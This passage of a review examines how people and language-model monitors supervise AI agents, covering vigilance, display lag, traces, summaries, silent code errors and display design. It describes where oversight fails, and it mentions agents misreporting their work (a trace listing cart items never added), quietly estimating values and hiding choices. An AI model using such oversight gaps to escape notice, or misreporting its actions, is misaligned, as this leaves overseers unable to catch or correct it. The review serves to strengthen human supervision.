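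Waiting can be sensible if the agent often recovers and intervening takes effort. It becomes a problem when the supervisor misjudges the cue. For example, grey text usually marks secondary information on a screen, so a supervisor might read a faint line correctly but assume it is routine. This is a guess about how people interpret displays and isn't based on a direct test with action logs.

A bright cue can also come to seem unimportant if often nothing harmful follows it. Bahodi and colleagues describe a driving study by Gupta and colleagues in which drivers had less confidence in skid warnings when many of them came early. The researchers suggested that drivers took early warnings as a sign that the system couldn't recognise danger. Something similar could happen to a supervisor whose coding agent highlights every deleted file, including hundreds of temporary ones. The highlighting makes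 the deletions easy to see but doesn't help the supervisor pick out the one that matters.

### Weak signals during a long watch

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. Over a two-hour session, they missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour than during it. This vigilance decrement is one of the main reasons to worry about people who supervise reliable machines, although Mackworth's participants were not supervising an agent.

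Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals over time. People may become less able to tell signals from normal events, an ability called sensitivity, or they may just become less willing to report them. See and colleagues concluded in a 1995 meta-analysis that sensitivity can fall, by an amount that depends on the task. Such conclusions are less secure if people raised hardly any false alarms to begin with, for the reason Skinner and Giesbrecht give.

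Either cause would most reduce detection of weak signals that people already miss fairly often. In the illustrative table below, the supervisor starts with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the criterion λ has risen by 0.5 after an hour.

| Signal | Hits at the start | Hits after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (d′ = 4.0) | 99% | 97% |
| Moderate (d′ = 2.5) | 80% | 64% |
| Weak (d′ = 1.0) | 26% | 13% |

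The supervisor loses half of the hits for the weak signal and almost none for the strong one. A fall of 0.5 in d′ would produce exactly the same hit rates as a rise of 0.5 in the criterion, because hit rates depend only on the difference between d′ and the criterion. Only the false alarm rate would differ, staying at 5 per cent if sensitivity fell and dropping to 1.6 per cent if caution rose. In a session with 100 normal events, that means about five false alarms or about two, a difference too small to show which change had occurred in one person.

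Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, looked for signs that people decline while supervising an automated system. They analysed data from 18 people who watched a simulated aircraft avoid obstacles. On each trial, the simulator announced in red whether it would turn left or right, and the participant judged whether that choice was correct. The simulator chose wrongly in 40 per cent of the 300 trials, which were spread over two days with breaks.

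Participants judged 97.6 per cent of the choices correctly, and their accuracy did not decline significantly during the experiment. But they became more bored and sleepier, moving from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point sleepiness scale. Their theta activity, which is brain activity between 4 and 8 cycles per second, also fell towards the end. Researchers associate theta activity with cognitive control and with noticing errors. When Somon and colleagues separated the trials, the fall was significant only after the simulator's errors.

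The fall could mean that participants were monitoring less closely, or that they had got used to frequent errors and needed less effort to recognise them. The task was forgiving, because the simulation froze until the participant answered, however long that took. A supervisor of a working agent seldom gets a clear prompt to judge each action, and may see an error only once a week.

The high accuracy also made a moderate decline hard to detect. If participants were equally accurate with right and wrong choices, 97.6 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 4. A fall of 0.5 in d′ would have reduced accuracy only to about 96 per cent. The result suggests that people can supervise prominent actions for over an hour with few mistakes. We can infer little from it about faint actions, which might be hard to judge from the start.

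### When an action is both faint and late

Faintness and delay probably compound each other, because supervisors need longer to notice a faint action and a late display leaves them less time to do so. This is an inference, as no published experiment appears to have tested supervisors with a display that was both faint and late.

The simplified version of N-SEEV gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the supervisor has 20 seconds to stop a harmful action and needs 8 to decide and act. That leaves 12 seconds for the display lag and for noticing. Suppose also that the supervisor looks somewhere new twice a second, and that a prominent action attracts one look in 5 and a faint one attracts one in 20.

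| Displayed action | Stopped in time without lag | Stopped in time with a lag of 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent | more than 99% | 83% |
| Faint | 71% | 34% |

The lag lowers detection by about 16 percentage points when the action is prominent and 37 when it is faint. The supervisor needs only a few looks to notice a prominent action, so can spare some of the time. Prominence doesn't help at every lag, however. If the display were 12 seconds late, the supervisor would have no time to notice either action.

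The assumption behind these figures, that lag doesn't change the action's salience, may be too optimistic. A log that updates every 30 seconds can add 15 lines at once. A single new line may draw the eye when it appears, but when 15 appear together, the movement doesn't single out any of them. The students who missed changes on the army map when a window closed faced a somewhat similar problem.

Supervisors may also dismiss an action more easily when it is shown late. If a live view of the work still looks normal, they may assume that the agent has already dealt with whatever the log now shows. They will sometimes be right, but in Norman's case of the leaking aircraft, the outcome looked normal because the autopilot was still compensating for the leak.

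### Do experts need less salience?

An experienced supervisor might reasonably object that only beginners need bright colours. Someone who knows where a problem will appear can look there without a prompt, and will find a small grey figure as useful as a large red one.

*Great expectations* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2013) provides some support for this. Participants did a manual tracking task while watching for alerts at several places around it, and alerts were more likely in some places than in others. Clutter and distance from the centre did less harm when an alert appeared where people expected one.

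People missed more alerts in unlikely places and responded to them more slowly, and poor visibility did more harm there. The faults that most need a supervisor's attention may be ones that nobody expected. In 25 simulator studies, pilots missed half of the first unexpected events outside the window. They missed only 23 per cent of later ones, so knowing that something could go wrong seems to have helped, in addition to flying skill. Inside the cockpit, however, an earlier unexpected event made no difference. Wickens and colleagues suspect that other differences between the studies hid the effect.

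How much an expert can rely on knowing where to look also depends on the display. An altimeter is always in the same place, so a pilot can learn to check it every few seconds, but a harmful tool call can be on any line of a coding agent's 200-line log. An experienced programmer who knows that the agent tends to make mistakes when it edits configuration files may read those lines carefully even if they are faint, but has no particular reason to look closely at a line where the agent copies a password file to an outside server for the first time.

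## Checking software agents through traces and summaries

A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug supervises it largely by reading. Besides the request and the changed program, the programmer can often read a plan the agent drafts before it starts, a trace listing each file it opens, command it runs or button it clicks, and a summary it writes at the end. Agents that use a web browser leave similar records, but the outcome may be a filled shopping cart or the answer to a question.

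A supervisor may see a software agent's action an hour late because they were in a meeting, even if the trace was up to date. They may also miss the decisive line in a clearly displayed trace because it is line 140 of 200. Several studies from 2026 tested people on similar traces and summaries, so they offer direct evidence about supervisors of software agents. However, they varied the content and organisation of the display, not its delay or contrast.

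### Coming back to a finished trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents. The interface shows the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser, a series of screenshots and a final answer.

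In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The researchers planted no errors. Of the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong, even with a person supervising.

In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

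Most supervisors would probably not watch the agent as it works. Eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave it running, do something else and review its work afterwards, largely because the agent was slow. Because supervisors who work this way choose to look later, a faster display would not reduce their delay in seeing the agent's actions.

Supervisors also have a lot to read when they return. Nine participants found the text, screenshots or plans verbose, repetitive or hard to make sense of. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives an example from Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents. The agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplace cities are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a supervisor about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

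A trace can mislead even a thorough reader. In the one pizza order that went wrong, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

### Summaries in place of the full trace

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation display justified the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. When estimating the price of museum memberships, for example, the agent assumed that the buyer did not want to bring guests.

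Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one, and participants could always consult the full trace.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
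| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification display did best at exposing errors, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on 23 judgements, so the gap between the flowchart and the specification is only six judgements. Each display also had its own tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly, and a flowchart shows little beyond that sequence. But participants also struggled when they couldn't see the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display.

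The third study therefore combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it showed the relevant text and screenshot with the important parts highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong, again because of the agent's own mistakes.

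| Measure | Original trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the hit rate did not change. The whole gain came from a drop in false alarms (right answers that participants rejected), from two with the original trace to none with the new one.

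Participants who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the redesigned display, but the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. Across all answers, participants were about 12 seconds faster on average. The evidence that confidence rose among those who missed an error is somewhat stronger, although that interval only just excludes zero.

The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. The ticks therefore gave supervisors no independent evidence of whether the agent had made a mistake.

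Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the displays, because someone who redoes the task hardly needs either of them. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Silent errors in code

Code is easier to check than the answer to an aquarium question because a programmer can run tests on it. But passing tests can give the programmer false confidence, because the code may still contain silent errors, which are faults that cause no visible failure and are found only by further checking.

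In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed two rounds of three short programming tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, contained a silent error in another and failed visibly in the third. Code with silent errors passed the tests that participants had to run before handing in their work, while code with visible failures failed them, and a comment beside the failed tests pointed out the problem. The experimenters had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

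In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A customer who had paid 50 pounds and received 50 back would still have a balance of 50. A careful reading of the code would reveal the error, as would a test with a charge and an equal refund. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 per cent, and easily identified the visible failures. Nine of twelve people fixed the refund error, but only one of twelve fixed an error in code that merged overlapping class times. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where the task required "less than", so a class from 9 to 10 merged with one from 10 to 11. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the experimenters chose.

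Skill in Python seems to have helped people resolve the silent errors. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. But in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they investigated a risk that followed from the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the error. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the error in 26. They fixed two more errors in other ways.

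This sequence differs from the framework by Gaube and colleagues, in which a supervisor must have access to a cue, detect it and interpret it. With a silent error, the program's behaviour provides no cue until somebody runs the right test. A clearer display of the test results would not have helped the people who never ran a test with a refund, but it might have helped in the five cases where the evidence was on the screen and the participant did not recognise it.

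After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. In the second round they resolved 51 per cent of silent errors, up from 28 per cent. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better, but they were no more likely to do extra checks. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because everyone had completed three more tasks by then.

### After a visible failure

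People may check more carefully when they have just seen the agent fail. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

Participants resolved about 39 per cent of the silent errors that came before the visible failure in the same round, so the 50 per cent they resolved straight after a failure is only a modest rise. The drop to 9 per cent after a single success is more surprising. If the success had only undone the effect of the failure, detection should have returned to around 39 per cent.

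The earlier tasks are not a clean baseline either, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first. The 11 tasks also came from only six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right. It justifies testing how long a failure keeps supervisors alert, but it is a poor basis for estimating that time.

### Why activity and confidence mislead

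In the coding experiment, an employer could not have learned much about whether people were supervising the agent properly from how active they were. Typing speed, deletions and mouse movement did not distinguish people who resolved a silent error from people who missed it. Someone who runs the same passing test ten times produces more recorded activity than someone who spends five minutes thinking about refunds.

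Pauses in typing were more informative. People who resolved an error spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 42 per cent for those who missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, but we can't tell which from the pauses. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8. They probably spent part of that time fixing the error, so we can't treat the extra five minutes as the time needed to find it.

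Eye movements did not reliably indicate whether people resolved an error. Across all participants, those who resolved an error made fewer fixations a minute than those who missed it. But the 16 people who resolved one silent error and missed another made slightly more fixations a minute on the task where they resolved the error. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish between the outcomes or between the types of task.

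In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left a silent error in place, they still rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.1 for the error with the class times, which almost everybody missed.

In the third Magentic-UI study, participants using the redesigned display were more confident after missing an error than after catching one. This isn't necessarily because they were arrogant. A supervisor who misses a silent error has seen plausible code and passing tests, and so has the same grounds for confidence as one who checks correct code. Catching an error gives a supervisor a reason to doubt the rest of the agent's work, which may explain the difference in confidence.

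Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more useful. The 16 people who resolved one silent error and missed another rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, out of 5, on the one they resolved. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, because someone who generally gave high ratings was not necessarily more thorough than someone who gave low ones.

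Gaze is even harder to interpret when an experiment contains no errors to find. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 72 people who completed three tasks in a simulated online shop. In some tasks, a chat assistant only recommended what to buy. In others, it put items in the cart, applied a coupon or chose the delivery option itself, and participants could undo its choices. The assistant briefly stated each recommendation or action to all participants, and for some it also previewed what it was going to do and gave a short reason. A preview is the opposite of display lag because it shows an action before it happens.

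Participants finished about 26 seconds sooner when the assistant acted, but their odds of reversing at least one of its choices were about three times as high. Participants who saw previews looked more at the chat and, after the assistant acted, looked at the updated cart or its controls about a third of a second sooner. Previews did not reliably change how often participants reversed a choice.

The researchers interpret the quicker glance as more efficient checking. That may be true, but they did not deliberately make the assistant fail, so the experiment can't show whether people caught more failures. A reversal could be a correction or a change of mind. With previews, people also looked back and forth between the chat and the controls less often when the assistant acted, which could mean that they checked more efficiently or that they checked less.

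The ratings of trust and unease from this experiment may be unreliable. One average is 5.18 on a scale that supposedly ended at 5, and the abstract describes unease as "enhanced" by the previews, but the results show that it fell.

### Checking the process or the result

Passi and Singh observed a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents under set conditions and then examines the outputs, traces and logs, rather than watching continuously as the agents work.

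One task used video of fruit flies. The agent had to calculate how fast each fly moved with a small light on and with it off, and then average the results across the flies. Its answer fell within the allowed margin, and the team at first thought it had succeeded. The trace showed that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group.

Suppose an agent is asked for the average speed of three flies but measures only the second. If the flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, the agent reports 10, which is the correct average. If the third fly moves at 25 instead, the average is 13, but the agent still reports 10. Checking the first answer would not reveal the faulty method.

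In another task, the agent had to label whether a walking fly's legs were planted or swinging at each moment. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, used a plot of the left and right legs as a quick check. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. Ryo was inspecting an intermediate result at a well-chosen point, and nobody was watching the agent's actions as they happened, although Passi and Singh discuss this as real-time monitoring.

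A supervisor can't catch every error by looking at the plot. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs, and the plot looks plausible because the legs still alternate.

The table compares what a supervisor could learn about errors from these studies by checking the result and by checking the process.

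| Error | Checking the result | Checking the process |
|---|---|---|
| An item is missing from the cart | The cart shows it | The trace lists the item as added |
| The agent estimated a ticket price | The total looks plausible | A detailed trace can show the estimate |
| One fly represented the group | The number is close enough | The calculation shows it |
| The code ignores refunds | Only a test with a refund shows it | The code shows it, but a summary may not |
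| The agent never opened the recipe section | Only a comparison with the website shows it | The trace has no line for what the agent didn't do |
| Labels are one frame out | The plot looks plausible | The code that joins the files shows it |

A supervisor who checks only the result will miss a poor method that happens to give a good answer, and any fault that the tests don't cover. They may also miss harm done along the way, such as the copied password file in an earlier example. Even if the result reveals such harm, it may be too late to intervene.

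Supervisors who check the process miss things the agent failed to do and anything the trace records incorrectly. They also tend to miss small errors in carrying out a sensible plan, especially when they read a summary. In most of the wrong lists from the recipe task, for example, the agent had gone to the right website but had not scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section. The step "Search the website for tuna appetisers" would have looked reasonable to a supervisor.

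The two kinds of check are useful together only if they draw on separate evidence. A supervisor who reads the agent's summary and then its explanation of how it reached the answer has consulted the same source twice. Passi and Singh warn that explanations a model gives afterwards may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The supervisor can get independent evidence by opening the cart or running a test that the agent didn't write.

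How much of an agent's process a supervisor needs to check depends on the task. If a script only has to rename 50 files and a backup exists, checking the new names is enough. In the fly laboratory, a result is believable partly because of the method behind it, so a correct number from a wrong method counts as a failure.

### Choices that nobody tells the supervisor about

Some of an agent's most important actions are choices it never points out. For example, it might drop incomplete records from an analysis. This may be reasonable, but it changes which people the conclusion applies to, and the supervisor might well have wanted a say in the decision.

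In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to measure how well a monitor finds such choices in software projects. The eight monitors they tested were all language models, so the scores don't directly measure how many of these choices a person would notice.

The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each. In the first, the researchers deleted several requirements from a task document, and the monitor had to find where the program followed rules that the document no longer mentioned. In the second, they changed five documented behaviours in a program in ways that its existing tests did not detect. For example, a program that should accept only exact matches now accepts answers with a similar meaning. The third part uses records of real people working with coding agents. In each record, the user later objected to something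 the agent had done, and the monitor had to identify that choice from the record up to the objection.

On the real sessions, the models identified at least one piece of the right evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of cases. This rose to 37 to 61 per cent when Sun and colleagues organised the record beforehand into linked groups of requests, actions and responses. Results varied more for the altered programs, where the models scored between 0.13 and 0.69 out of 1 for correctly describing what had changed, as judged by two other language models.

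On average, three of the models found the right evidence in 67 per cent of real sessions in the shortest third of the records, but in 42 per cent of those in the longest third. Language models may therefore be least reliable for reading long traces, which is where delegating the reading would save a supervisor the most time.

The real sessions also leave out the most worrying cases, in which an agent makes a harmful choice that the user never discovers. They include only choices that a user eventually objected to.

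### Buried text and faint text

A decisive line in the middle of a long trace resembles a faint signal because the supervisor may never notice it. Some ideas from research on displays also apply to traces. A supervisor who has time to read only some of the lines will miss more as the trace gets longer. Hit and false-alarm rates are still useful measures. Two factors from the SEEV model also seem relevant: effort when a line is behind a closed panel, and expectancy when it is where nobody expects trouble.

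Measurements of how well people detect low-contrast signals don't apply to reading traces, because they concern whether the eye can distinguish an item from its background. A supervisor who reaches the decisive line, say line 140 of 200, can read it without difficulty. Doubling the contrast of all 200 lines would leave that line as hard to find as before. It is reasonable to call the line "low salience" if that means nothing draws the eye to it, but we can't infer from the label how many supervisors will miss it.

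The results from AgentMonBench suggest that long traces can be harder to check even when nothing is hard to see. The language models received the traces as text, so brightness and font size could not affect them, yet they found less of the evidence in long records. This is only suggestive, because Sun and colleagues compared different sessions, and the long ones may have contained more difficult choices.

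Finding the relevant line may not be enough either. The redesigned display for Magentic-UI highlighted relevant passages, and one participant said they might have missed something without the highlighting. But participants caught no more wrong answers with it than without it. A reader also has to compare the line with what the task required, which participants in experiments on the visibility of lights or map symbols don't have to do to the same degree. In the code that merged class times, the error was one extra character in a legible line, and 11 of 12 programmers left it there.

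## Designing displays for oversight

The designer of a supervisor's display decides what to show, when to show it and how prominently. Each decision has a drawback, usually that it takes up the supervisor's time or attention. Researchers have tested some options on people who supervised robots, drones or a simulated nuclear plant. Other options, such as time stamps, are supported more by reasoning than by experiments.

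### What to show: goals, reasons and predicted outcomes

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation-awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model to guide what an agent's display should contain. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes three levels of information. The examples in the table are invented.

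| SAT level | Information about the agent | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal, plan, current action and progress | "Deleting unused accounts: 40 of 212 done" |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "Unused means no login for 90 days" |
| 3 | Predicted outcome, uncertainty and likelihood of error | "172 deletions to go; 6 accounts have no login record" |

Level 1 covers the goal and actions, level 2 the reasons, and level 3 the predicted outcome. The reasons can reveal a fault that the other levels don't show. If the team had wanted to delete accounts unused for a year, a supervisor could watch all 212 deletions without seeing anything wrong until the display showed the 90-day cutoff.

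Whether such information helps seems to depend on the supervisor's job, according to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments. In six experiments, people judged an agent's proposals, and more information mostly helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones without adding to their workload. In five others, people supervised an agent and could intervene, and they also tended to do better with more information. In the remaining six, people only watched, and the benefit is unclear, partly because they had little to do that the experimenters could score. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the field, and some had as few as ten participants.

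The review also describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, the displays showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled. Operators responded faster to problems, noticed more deviations in the plant and reported less workload. In the third, an agent started up the whole plant by itself, and separate displays listed its current step, its next actions and its history. Operators with these displays noticed fewer deviations than operators without them, and checked less of the plant's information.

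The third experiment is direct evidence that showing supervisors an agent's actions can make them worse at detecting faults. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not keep up with both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays distracted them from the plant. But the agent did far more in this experiment than the automation did in the other two, so we can't tell how much of the harm the separate displays caused.

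Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested the effect of showing supervisors an agent's reasoning. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent recommended route changes, some of them wrong. In one experiment, where participants had information about only the current route, access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent about its recommendations, but adding information that made the situation ambiguous made them more complacent. In the other experiment, where participants also had information about the suggested route, access to the reasoning made little difference.

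One explanation is that the agent's reasons helped most when people had no other way to check its advice. Someone who can compare the two routes on a map doesn't need the agent to explain why one is better. If so, a designer with limited space should give the evidence priority over the explanation. But this comparison is between two separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test.

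More information can also take attention from other work. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators did several tasks at once while an automated system took over some of the work. A display of the system's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding of the situation. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding this information by default and offering it on demand. The aviators were operating as well as supervising, so they probably had less attention to spare than someone who only supervises.

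Supervisors will open on-demand information mainly when they already suspect a fault. In the accounts example, nothing about the deletions would prompt a supervisor to click "Reasons". The display should therefore always show the rule that determines which accounts the agent deletes, but it can hide the agent's explanation of how it found the database.

*Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training* (Buchner, 2025) compared traditional displays with three-dimensional views in experiments on spacecraft operations. The three-dimensional views improved situation awareness when people only monitored the spacecraft, and improved performance when they could intervene. Showing the same kind of view in a virtual reality headset brought no further benefit.

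### Touch as a second channel

A supervisor who is already watching several panels might be able to follow an agent's actions by touch. The Michigan experiment, in which people were fastest when they could feel the operator's joystick, suggests this but does not establish it. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) cites two studies in which a vibrating vest or belt guided people's attention to important events and improved their performance. It also cites evidence that people can misjudge where a vibration is and what it means.

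These findings suggest using touch for simple messages. A wristband could vibrate when a coding agent is about to do something irreversible, and the supervisor could then read the details on the screen. If it vibrated for each of 200 tool calls, the supervisor would probably soon ignore it.

### When to show it: time stamps and predictions

If the agent's computer stamps each action with the time, the display can show how old the information is. "14 seconds ago" is easier to use than "10:42:07" because the supervisor doesn't have to subtract. The agent's clock and the display's clock must agree. If the agent's clock is 5 seconds fast, an action from 14 seconds ago will appear to be only 9 seconds old.

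If the newest entry on the display is 40 seconds old, either the agent has done nothing since or the connection has failed. The supervisor can tell which if the agent's computer sends a regular signal even when the agent is idle. For example, "last action 40 seconds ago, connection checked 1 second ago" would show that the agent has paused. A running counter on every line would add distracting movement, so it may be better to show one age for the whole panel and highlight it only when the delay is long enough to matter.

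A predictive display goes further and estimates the present state from old data. The simplest version assumes that a moving object keeps its speed v. If the display lag is L seconds, the estimated position is

x̂(t) = x(t − L) + v(t − L) · L

If a picture is 2 seconds old and shows a robot arm moving at 0.3 metres per second, the display draws the arm 0.6 metres further along than the picture shows. If the arm has been accelerating steadily at a, this estimate is wrong by ½ · a · L², where L is the lag, so doubling the lag quadruples the error. With an acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, the error is 0.2 metres at a lag of 2 seconds and 0.8 metres at 4 seconds.

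A display that predicts an agent's current position from delayed data can hide the faults a supervisor is looking for. The prediction extends the agent's earlier behaviour, and a fault is often a departure from that behaviour. If a robot arm swerves towards a worker, a display with a 2-second lag will show it continuing safely for another 2 seconds. A designer can reduce this risk by drawing the predicted position as an outline and keeping the last measured position visible, so that the supervisor can tell the two apart.

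The review by van de Merwe and colleagues describes experiments in which people supervised drones and sometimes had to steer them away from hazards. The supervisors' situation awareness improved when the display showed a drone's previous, present or projected path. This supports showing planned movements, but the review doesn't indicate that the display was delayed, so the finding isn't evidence that a predictive display can compensate for lag.

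### Announcing the next action

An agent can also announce what it is about to do. If the announcement comes P seconds before the action, the earlier condition for stopping the action in time becomes

L + N + D + A ≤ W + P

where L is the display lag, N, D and A are the times to notice, decide and act, and W is the intervention window measured from the action itself. A supervisor who needs 18 seconds to respond and has a display lag of 5 seconds normally needs a window of 23 seconds. With 20 seconds' notice, a window of 3 seconds is enough.

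Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, tested ways to announce the next move of an industrial robot arm, which moved to one of six coloured squares. A screen on the robot showed eyes looking at the next square, an arrow pointing to it, or nothing. The eyes or arrow appeared one second before the arm moved. Participants chose the square they expected as quickly as they could. The first study had 42 participants, and an exact repeat had another 42.

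| Average time to choose the correct square | First study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.7 s | 3.6 s |
| Arrow | 4.1 s | 3.8 s |
| No announcement | 4.4 s | 4.1 s |

Partway through, the eyes or arrow indicated the wrong square on two trials in a row. Participants then slowed down, and those who saw the eyes were no longer significantly faster than those who got no announcement. Their advantage largely returned in later trials without errors. In the first study, average trust in the robot with eyes fell from 3.8 to 2.4 on a five-point scale and then recovered to 3.4.

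These participants were predicting movements, not looking for faults. Even so, when the experimenters asked at the end whether the robot had done anything wrong, 47 of the 56 people who had seen the eyes or arrows described the mismatch. An announcement gives a supervisor something to compare the action with. Many participants in an earlier experiment missed the mismatches, but the researchers had not told them that the eyes and arrows predicted the robot's movements. Supervisors may therefore need to know what an announcement means before they can use it to find faults.

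Comparing an agent's announcement with its action works only if people look at both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that experienced developers sometimes treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. A supervisor who reads "I will update the test files" and then looks away would not notice if the agent also updated the payment system.

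### Holding irreversible actions

Holding an agent's action until the supervisor has seen and approved it is the most dependable remedy for display lag, provided that the supervisor reads the request. The lag then delays the agent but doesn't reduce the supervisor's time to intervene. The software should also start any time limit when the request appears on the supervisor's screen, treat silence as a refusal, and carry out exactly the action that the supervisor saw.

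Holding every action for approval would be slow. In the earlier example, 200 approvals at 12 seconds each took 40 minutes. If only five of the 200 actions are irreversible, holding just those five adds one minute, so the supervisor can spend longer on each.

The difficulty is deciding which actions to hold. A coding agent may have permission to read customer records and to post to a public website, but doing both could publish private data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concerns this problem. In its experiment, 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's proposed actions using one of four screens, with no other task competing for their attention.

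Two of those screens contained the same facts about the action, the rules and the agent's earlier steps. One listed the steps chronologically, and the other linked them to their combined consequence. Comparing the two separates the effect of organising information from the effect of adding it. The volunteers also judged legitimate requests. Without these, a screen that made people refuse everything would look excellent.

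### How prominently: trends and missed events

A slow change can be dangerous without ever catching the eye, as the turning control wheel was in Norman's fuel-leak case. A trend indicator measures the change and displays its direction or its likely end point. For an autopilot that is correcting more and more, a useful figure is the time left before it reaches its limit:

time left = (limit − current correction) / rate of increase

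If the autopilot's correction is at 70 per cent of its limit and rising by 3 percentage points a minute, it will reach the limit in 10 minutes. The display can change colour only when the time remaining drops below, say, 15 minutes, so that the supervisor gets a sudden signal of a gradual change.

The designer has to choose how far back to measure the rate. If each reading can be off by about 2 percentage points, a rate based on two readings a minute apart has a typical error of 2.8 points a minute, nearly as large as the rate itself. With readings ten minutes apart, the error falls to 0.28 points a minute. But if the change is speeding up, the ten-minute measurement reflects the rate about five minutes ago, so the indicator adds a lag.

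In the multi-robot experiment, people corrected drifting robots sooner when an icon flagged them, which gives some support for marking a worsening state. However, the icons were simple warnings that didn't show how quickly a robot was drifting or when it would stop.

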